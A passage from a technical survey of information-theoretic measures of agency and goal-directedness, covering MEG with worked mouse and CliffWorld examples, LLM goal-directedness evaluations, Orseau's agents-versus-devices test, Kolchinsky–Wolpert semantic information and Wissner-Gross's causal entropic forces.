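Leakage is never less than mutual information and can be much greater. If a sensor misreads the bit in the matching example 10% of the time, its mutual information is 0.531 bits but its leakage is log₂ 1.8, or 0.848 bits. An agent that uses the sensor raises its chance of getting a chosen outcome from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

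Issa and colleagues also give an example, originally from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which the two measures rank observations in opposite order. The table uses an 80-bit secret.

| Observation | Mutual information (bits) | Leakage (bits) | Chance of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the whole secret one time in eight, otherwise only that it hasn't | 10.2 | 77 | 1 in 8 |
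| Always reveals the first 11 bits | 11 | 11 | 1 in 2⁶⁹ |

An agent that needs the whole secret should choose the first observation, even though it supplies less mutual information.

### Why the entropy bound still holds

Touchette and Lloyd's bound holds in all of these examples because it limits how predictable a controller can make the result, not how many results the controller can choose among. An agent without the password gets the outcome 0 almost every time, so the outcome is already almost perfectly predictable. Learning the password adds a million bits of capacity but barely increases the entropy that the agent can remove.

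In Jafar's parity channel, an agent that can't see the coin always leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether its number will get through. An agent that sees the coin can send a number of the wrong parity every time, so the outcome is always a blank. It has observed 1 bit and removed 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows. This is true whether the channel accepts two numbers or a million.

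## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how useful it is to think of an agent as having a goal, whereas capacity measures what the agent could bring about and optimization power measures how good its results are. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases MEG on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. Under this definition, behaviour is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming the system pursues that function improves predictions of its actions.

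### Building the score

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Some cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes where it is, moves one way or the other, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. Calculating the score takes four steps:

1. Draw a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Here the variables are the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D and the result T. S affects D, and both affect T.
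2. Choose a decision variable and a utility function. Here the decision is D, and the utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For every average utility that some policy could attain, find the policy with that average whose actions have the highest entropy, given what the agent knows when it acts. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The resulting family runs from a mouse that always gets the cheese, through one that moves at random, to one that always avoids the cheese.
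4. Find the policy π* in this family that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is its advantage over uniform guessing:

MEG = average of log₂ π*(action | situation) − log₂(1 / number of actions).

An agent doesn't have to be optimal to count as goal-directed, because the family covers every level of success. For a single decision, each policy in the family chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β again measures rationality.

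Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the two moves weights of 2 and 1/2, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log₂0.8 + 0.2 × log₂0.2 = −0.722, compared with −1 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.278 bits, or 0.19 in the paper's natural-log units. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

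We can learn more about the measure from a choice with three options. Suppose three tunnels lead to zero, one and two pieces of cheese, and each piece is worth one unit of utility.

| Mouse's behaviour | Average pieces | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the two-piece tunnel | 2 | 1.585 |
| Alternates between the one-piece and two-piece tunnels | 1.5 | 0.285 |
| Takes the two-piece tunnel three times in four, otherwise the empty one | 1.5 | 0.285 |
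| Always takes the one-piece tunnel | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the empty tunnel | 0 | 1.585 |

The two mice that average 1.5 pieces behave differently but get the same score. Under π*, the log-probability of each action is β times its utility minus a constant, so two mice with the same average utility have the same average log-probability. When the utility function is known, MEG therefore depends only on the agent's average utility. The mouse that always takes the one-piece tunnel is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero because it gets no more cheese than a mouse that chooses at random.

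For a single decision, MEG equals the smallest KL divergence from uniformly random behaviour needed to achieve the observed average utility. This is the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure of optimization, applied to actions, except that MEG is also positive when behaviour does worse than chance.

### Decisions in sequence

When an agent makes several decisions, MEG adds up the predictive gains. MacDermott and his co-authors adapted a framework from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The framework uses causal entropy, the sum of the entropies of the agent's actions, each conditioned only on what the agent knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories instead would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.

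Suppose one button always opens the same room and another opens one of four rooms at random. Maximizing the entropy of the whole trajectory means pressing the second button 80% of the time, which is an odd model of someone with no goal. Maximizing causal entropy means pressing each button half the time.

A Markov decision process has exactly one maximum-entropy policy for each attainable utility, and soft value iteration finds it by working backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus a "soft" maximum of the values available at the next step, (1/β) × ln Σ e^(β × value). The policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × value). As with a single decision, the log-probabilities of a whole sequence average to β times total utility minus a constant, so the score still depends only on average utility.

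### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties for a known utility function:

- Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of available actions. Uniformly random behaviour scores zero, and an agent that follows the only optimal policy gets the maximum.
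- The score is zero if the agent's decisions can't affect the utility.

MEG is scale-invariant because it fits β to the behaviour. If β were fixed at 1, the predicted probability that the cheese-seeking mouse goes the right way would be 88% with utilities of 1 and −1, but 98% with utilities of 2 and −2. Doubling the utilities would then make the mouse look more goal-directed, even though its preferences and behaviour were the same. MEG halves β when the utilities double, so the prediction doesn't change.

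MEG avoids MacDermott's earlier impossibility result because, like Garrabrant's measure, it isn't convex-linear. It also isn't monotonic, since it rises again as performance drops below chance.

The score's upper bound grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time in 100 separate trials scores 27.8 bits, while a perfect mouse with a single trial scores 1 bit. The score is best interpreted, as MacDermott and his co-authors do, as the amount of evidence that behaviour isn't random. Comparing how goal-directed two agents are would require the same decision problem for both.

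In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) challenge how MEG treats goals an agent can't influence. They argue that in a maze with no cheese, wandering about is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other, so every agent would count as goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero for every mouse in this maze, but point out that zero is also the highest score possible there. This would be a problem if MEG were a percentage of the maximum, but it is measured in bits, and zero bits just means that the behaviour provides no evidence either way.

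### Unknown goals

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of a chosen set of target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care.

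The targets may need to include the agent's instructions. Suppose a robot hears "red" or "blue" at random and always fetches a ball of that colour. It scores 1 bit if the targets are the ball's colour and the instruction, but zero if the colour is the only target, because it fetches each colour half the time.

The paper also proves that if an agent's decisions can affect a target T only through some intermediate variables S, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. For example, a mouse that can get cheese only by opening a door will appear at least as goal-directed towards the open door as towards the cheese. The proof gives each state of the door a utility equal to the average utility of what follows from it. Every policy then has the same average utility under the door's utility function as under the cheese's, so any prediction of behaviour based on the cheese can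 also be made using the door.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer needn't look arbitrarily far into the future for signs of goal-directedness, since an agent with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow. The theorem also means that the observer can't tell from the score whether the mouse values the cheese or only the open door, because the door always scores at least as high.

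### Algorithms and CliffWorld

For a known utility function, the algorithm starts with some value of β, uses soft value iteration to find the corresponding policy, and compares that policy's average utility with the agent's. It raises β if the agent does better and lowers it if the agent does worse. The function being maximised has only one peak, so this search finds the right value.

When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm uses a neural network to represent the utility of each state and adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound. Both algorithms must be able to try out different policies in the agent's environment, so records of past behaviour alone aren't enough.

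MacDermott and co-authors tested both in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30% of the time. Each step gives a reward of 10 on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy except for a certain share of random moves. The table gives scores in nats.

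| Share of random moves | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as behaviour becomes more random. In the first row, where 10% of the agent's moves are random, the known-utility score is 94% lower than the 37.8 nats of an agent that never moves at random, although most of the moves are still optimal. This is probably because a few random steps onto the cliff greatly reduce the average reward, and this score depends only on average reward. The neural network could find a utility function that fitted the same moves much better.

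In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal.

| Size of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally lowered the known-utility score, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The trend reversed slightly between sizes 3 and 4. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if it were pursuing a narrower goal. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This shouldn't happen if the network can represent the actual reward, so the search probably missed the best utility function.

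### A coding theorem for recorded behaviour

MEG measures how much storage a code built for π* saves. Recording which tunnel a mouse takes each day requires 1.585 bits per choice if nothing is known about the mouse. If the mouse averages 1.5 pieces of cheese, π* gives the tunnels probabilities of 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%, and the matching code uses 3.11, 1.90 and 0.70 bits for them. As in Wentworth's code for utilities, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by the same amount. But here the mouse's behaviour determines that amount, which is 1.20 bits per piece of cheese, so the arbitrary scale of the utilities doesn't matter.

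*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a general argument which implies that this saving is exactly the most the recorder can guarantee knowing only the mouse's average success.

1. Under the code for π*, the average length depends only on the average amount of cheese. Every mouse that averages 1.5 pieces therefore takes 1.30 bits per choice, whatever its habits.
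2. One mouse that averages 1.5 pieces behaves exactly like π*. By the source coding theorem, no code can record its choices in fewer than 1.30 bits on average.
3. No code can therefore guarantee a saving of more than 1.585 − 1.30 = 0.285 bits for all such mice, and the code for π* guarantees exactly that. This is the mouse's MEG.

*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Ziebart's 2010 thesis on the causal entropy framework, extended this worst-case guarantee to sequential decisions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) adds a betting interpretation, similar to Kelly's, for games with several players. The maximum-entropy prediction also maximizes the growth rate that a gambler can guarantee when betting on the players' actions at uniform odds. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, a gambler who can see the cheese should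 stake 60% of their capital on the mouse going towards it, which makes their capital grow by 0.278 doublings per bet.

MEG therefore has a task, a converse and an achievability result, but the task is prediction. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) likewise describes the underlying result as being about prediction problems scored by log-probability. The theorem uses the goal only as a quantity whose average the recorder knows. The proof would be the same if that quantity were the mouse's distance from a wall, whether or not the mouse cared about it.

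The guarantee also doesn't show that the goal is the best explanation. A recorder who knows more about the mouse's habits can save more bits than the mouse's MEG, and the extra saving is the KL divergence of the actual behaviour from π*. For the mouse that always takes the one-piece tunnel, the goal of getting cheese saves nothing, while the rule "always the one-piece tunnel" saves all 1.585 bits. MEG compares a goal with uniform guessing, which is a weak baseline. A fairer test of Dennett's idea would compare the goal with the best simple rule that doesn't mention one.

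When the utility function is unknown, the recorder also has to store which function the code uses. Yudkowsky's minimum message length approach counts the bits needed to state the goal. MEG leaves them out, so it can overstate the evidence for goal-directedness when the class of utility functions is large and the records are short.

The score's one link to achievement is that, like the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, it reflects how hard it is to match an average result by luck, provided that only the moves are left to chance. An agent moving at random would find the cheese in at least 80 of 100 trials only about once in 1.8 billion sets of 100 trials.

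### Easy goals, reversed goals and habits

If one of eight corridors contains cheese and a mouse always finds it, the score is 3 bits. If four of them contain cheese, a mouse that always finds some scores only 1 bit, however determined it is. The score is lower because it measures evidence of goal-directedness, and success at an easy task could well be an accident. A low score therefore can't rule out a strong desire for something easy to get.

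A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, and indeed a mouse can avoid cheese reliably only if its moves depend on where the cheese is. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance.

The choice of variables is a more serious problem. If the targets include the agent's own actions and the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They avoid trivial scores by excluding actions from the targets, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as another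 option. But if the targets omit what the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low.

Rajcic and Søgaard take this point further with the example of a mouse that runs to some cheese. It may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry, and they see no general way to tell such goals apart without impractically precise definitions. They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each has to guess what the other will do, and modelling this mutual influence quickly becomes intractable. A researcher could still score one mouse by treating the other's behaviour as a fixed part of the maze, but the score would apply only to that pair.

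They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and his co-authors concede much of this, since they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. But once the variables and the utility function are fixed, the number of bits is as objective as any other measure of predictive accuracy.

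MEG also measures goal-directedness only under the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left. A mouse that follows the smell and a mouse that turns left out of habit both score 1 bit. If someone then places the cheese at random, the first mouse still scores 1 bit and the second scores zero. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating the score under deliberate changes to the environment, which might separate real goals from coincidental ones, but they leave this for future work.

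### Ability and effort in language models

An agent can also get a low score because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. Tom Everitt had also worked on MEG, but the new measure has no entropy in it:

goal-directedness = (actual reward − random reward) / (reward with full use of abilities − random reward).

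The team estimated a model's abilities from separate subtasks. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model measured a single block when that was its only job, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that well. If random choices gave a height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and the model actually reached 16 cm, it would score 0.5. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by using them fully.

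They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, on this task and three others. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Prompting models to "really go for it" helped, but didn't raise their scores to 1.

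The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. The method assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a short subtask than on a long task. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect a hidden goal, whereas MEG with an unknown utility function is meant to.

Researchers were still looking for an accepted definition of goal-directedness in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in AI systems. In the meantime, it points to a system's time horizon, which tracks agency without identifying a goal. The time horizon is the highest task difficulty at which the system still succeeds about half the time.

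*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites MEG but instead compares an agent's moves with optimal ones. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A utility function that gave the key some value might predict these moves better than one based only on the goal square, but the agent may just have learned that keys are usually worth having.

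Arghal and her colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of the grid, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some moves that look like a lack of commitment to the goal may therefore be sensible given a mistaken belief about where things are. A score based only on behaviour in the true grid can't distinguish such mistakes from a lack of commitment.

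## Other informational criteria for what counts as an agent

MEG compares a goal only with random guessing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already proposed a stricter test in *Agents and Devices*, which compares goals with rules that don't involve any goal.

### Goals against rules

They call a system a device when an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by a goal and works out its actions from that. One can describe any physical system either way, so the question is which kind of description predicts its behaviour better. The observer starts with even odds, and Bayes' rule then gives

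P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all candidate goals, and M_device is the same average over all candidate rules. In the most general version, a candidate with a description ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). If it gives the observed actions a probability p, it adds 2^(−ℓ) × p to the average, which corresponds to a message of ℓ + log₂(1/p) bits. This extends Yudkowsky's minimum message length by adding a rival explanation.

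Suppose a rule takes 20 bits to state, a goal takes 12, and both predict every action with certainty. The goal is 8 bits shorter, so if there are no other plausible explanations, the odds favour an agent by 256 to 1. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but a wish to reach the ground doesn't. For the neural network in the Go program AlphaGo, the rule is an enormous list of numbers and the goal is just to win. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

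Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and an agent could make mistakes at an unknown rate. The candidate rules chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. There were 24 such situations and about 280 trillion possible rules, not counting those with some randomness. Although the priors were uniform, learning a rule still took bits, because the first move in each new situation took 2 bits to record. The table converts the paper's results to bits.

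| What the triangle did | Bits using rules | Bits using goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The straight run to a balloon favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. The test also classified the slow run as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and the simple rules predicted that route even less well.

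One weakness of the test is that it compares only two explanations. On the random run, both took more than the 200 bits needed to write down 100 moves with four options each, so both did worse than guessing. The test still gave a 92% probability of a device.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing this behaviour took 93.0 bits with rules and 132.9 bits with a fixed goal, so the triangle looked like a device. When the researchers changed the observer's idea of an agent to allow occasional changes of goal, the goal-based description of the same behaviour fell to 43.7 bits, and the triangle looked like an agent.

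McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and goal. A triangle that runs in circles is therefore optimal for some goal, even if that goal isn't chasing a balloon. Even random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for an agent with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to pass one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look identical and the driver can't remember whether one has gone by. Always turning or never turning is sure to fail. The best policy is to toss a coin at each junction, which works a quarter of the time.

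Description lengths partly answer this objection, because a goal that rewards running in circles is unlikely to be shorter than the rule for running in circles. But the lengths depend on the language the observer uses, and they limit how strongly behaviour can favour agency. Any agent can also be described as a device whose rule contains a general planning program and the agent's goal, and this description is longer only by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 500 bits, no behaviour can favour agency by more than 500 bits.

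Orseau and his co-authors also suggest penalizing rules for the computing time they need. The test might then favor goals too much, because it doesn't penalize agents for the computing time they use to plan, so they propose counting the length of a goal twice. The theory gives no particular reason to choose a factor of two. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that judgements of agency also depend on where an observer draws a system's boundary and which variables count as causes.

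Looking inside a system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the raw weights could not identify which task each network had learned. This was a hard test because very different weights can do the same job. Probes of a network's activity may do better.

Like MEG, this theory applies to prediction. If some rule with an ℓ-bit description fits a system, recording the system's behaviour with the weighted average of all the rules takes at most ℓ more bits than recording it with that rule, however long the record gets. Bayes' rule gives the fewest errors in telling agents from devices only if the systems an observer meets occur in the proportions that the priors assume.

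### Information that keeps a system in existence

A system's survival is a more concrete matter than whether a goal describes it well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs in order to go on existing. They measure it as follows:

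1. Choose a system, an environment, a period of time, and a viability function, which scores how well the system still exists at the end of the period.
2. Calculate the mutual information between the system and the environment at the start.
3. Scramble some of this information by merging states of the environment, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. Then let events run and measure viability.
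4. Find the scrambling that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged. The information that remains is the semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, which is information about its environment that helps it keep existing. For example, a bird that has hidden food for the winter may starve if someone moves it to another forest, because its memories no longer match its surroundings. By contrast, moving rocks between fields hardly affects whether they crumble within a year, and hurricanes that trade places over equally warm seas still survive for an hour.

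In their worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five locations in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and walks towards it, eating as soon as it is within one location of the food. It has log₂5 = 2.32 bits of information. If the food is in one of the three middle locations, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to tell these three apart. Merging them leaves three cases with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the semantic information is

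0.2 × log₂5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) + 0.2 × log₂5 = 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to survival. If someone scrambles everything, the agent walks to a random location and misses the food 24% of the time.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also calculate the value of the information. They measure a system's viability by its negative entropy, because its parts can be arranged in far more ways when it is dead than when it is alive. They prove that a system with high entropy can't survive reliably. For example, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and can function in only 2¹⁰ of them, an entropy of 55 bits means it is in a working state at most about half the time. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, because a system that doesn't function can also have low entropy.

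By this measure, the agent's information about the food is worth 22.1 bits of viability, or 9.5 bits per bit of information. A little information can be worth a lot if it gives access to something valuable, as a password to a million-bit channel does. But most of the 22.1 bits come from setting the dead state's internal entropy to 100 bits in the model. If it were set to 1,000 bits, the information would be worth roughly ten times as much.

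The amount of semantic information also doesn't indicate whether that information helps the agent. In a variant of the model, the agent walks away from the food. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider this an advantage, because they think a theory of meaning should allow a system to be mistaken.

The task here, staying in existence, is defined independently of the information the system has about its environment. But semantic information does not limit how well any agent can do that task. In the food example, an agent that ignored its information and took one step left, then two steps right, would find the food by the third step, before it starved. Survival in this world therefore requires zero bits, and the 1.37 bits measure only what an agent with the original habits needs to keep.

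Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, came closer to a proven limit. They simulated a forager that moves in a straight line until it detects food within a distance R, turns towards it once, and collects any food that comes within a smaller distance r. They defined viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They added noise to the forager's sense of direction and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

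Extra precision hardly lengthened the forager's life beyond a threshold of

log₂(π / arcsin(r/R)) bits per detection.

If the forager can sense food from twice the distance at which it can collect it, any heading within 30° of the food's direction brings it close enough to collect the food. These headings span 60°, a sixth of a full circle, so the threshold is log₂6, or about 2.58, bits of information about direction. Below the threshold, the forager sometimes missed its target and its expected lifetime fell. The threshold didn't depend on the forager's speed or on which of four search strategies it used.

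For the narrower task of never missing food at the edge of the sensor's range, this threshold is an exact limit. No sensor can narrow a full circle to a sixth of one with less than log₂6 bits, and the noisy sensor in the simulation uses exactly that many. The limit applies only to a forager that chooses its heading once. Survival also doesn't require catching every meal, and where food is plentiful enough, even a forager with a useless sense of direction can live almost indefinitely.

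Recent work has mostly extended the framework to new systems. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reviews the framework and describes a proposed experiment in a flow reactor. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) replaces survival with a drug's effectiveness and notes that the result depends strictly on when one measures it. This is a reasonable use of the mathematics, but the designer now supplies the goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

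Their own version doesn't avoid it entirely, because the scientist still chooses the viability function. They acknowledge this, and argue that existing is at least a precondition for nearly every other goal. But many purposeful systems don't act to preserve themselves. Deep Blue had excellent information about the chessboard, but losing a game didn't make it fall apart, so none of that information was semantic. A salmon that finds its way upstream and dies after spawning uses its information in a way that shortens its life. Semantic information measures self-maintenance, so it can miss agents that aim at something else.

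### A force towards more futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a bolder proposal, that a single physical principle might explain intelligent behaviour. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states from which its possible futures are most diverse. They measured this diversity by the entropy of the paths that the system might take over a time τ, starting from its present state:

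force = T × (the slope of path entropy at the present state).

The constant T sets the strength of the force. Empowerment counts only the variety that an agent can control, while path entropy includes variety that comes from noise.

Suppose a walker in a corridor of five cells steps left or right at random, and a step into an end wall bounces it back into the neighbouring cell. From an end cell, both choices lead to the same place, so the first step has no entropy and the second has 1 bit. Over two steps, path entropy is 1 bit from an end cell, 1.5 bits from the cell next to it and 2 bits from the middle. The force would therefore push the walker towards the middle.

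Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart. They explained that an upright pole can reach any other angle with less energy, so more paths are open to it. In a puzzle modelled on animal tool-use tests, a large disc could not enter a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pushed down on two handles together and so pulled an object within reach.

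Complex behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and its time horizon was long enough. For the pole, the force had to supply enough energy to lift it, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

These results are striking for such a simple rule, but four hand-built puzzles are a small sample, and the rule favours freeing an object whether or not anyone wants it freed. Moving to the centre of a box is also weak evidence for this principle in particular, because other principles produce similar behaviour. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) maximizes a quantity based on how quickly small disturbances grow, and its simulated ball also stays away from the walls. The paper notes that empowerment has the same effect.

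The most serious criticism is that the force is a postulate, whereas ordinary entropic forces follow from known physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecules have more ways to be coiled than straight, so random motion tends to coil them. No known mechanism makes a particle respond to the variety of its future paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer introduced their force by generalizing the usual formula from present arrangements to future paths, then derived its effects. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* described them as having "proposed the existence of a force", and Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, wrote of a "modified version of thermodynamics".

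They also suggested that an agent might estimate the force by simulating possible futures with a learned model of its world. This makes sense, but it turns the proposal into a decision rule for something that can already plan. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) uses it this way, for agents that navigate by moving towards higher path entropy.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the published formula doesn't produce the reported behaviour. If time moves in steps, path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the individual steps. In the simulated systems, the noise at each step is the same wherever the system is. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, for example, each step contributes 2.05 bits, so ten steps contribute 20.5 bits from every starting point. Path entropy therefore has no slope, and the force is zero. If time is continuous, path entropy is infinite, and making it finite requires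 a comparison with some reference motion that the original paper didn't specify.

Kappen added that elastic walls don't help, because a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that doesn't. The corridor is a counterexample, since a bounce there can merge two different paths into one. Walls may therefore explain the particle-in-a-box result, but it is harder to see how they would make a pole swing up. Kappen acknowledged that hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation results.

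*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance, which requires no new force. The observer treats every available future path as equally likely. If three paths begin with a left turn and one with a right turn, the observer should expect a left turn 75% of the time. Unlike the force, this prediction about behaviour can be tested without changing physics. But like the earlier model that pressed a random button 80% of the time, the interpretation wrongly treats outcomes that depend on chance as though the agent could choose them.

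Balancing a pole and retrieving an object are tasks that can be defined without path entropy, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't prove that path entropy limits success at either one, or that maximizing it guarantees success. Path entropy does set an exact limit on the task of recording which path a system takes, by Shannon's source coding theorem, if the system has a finite number of paths.
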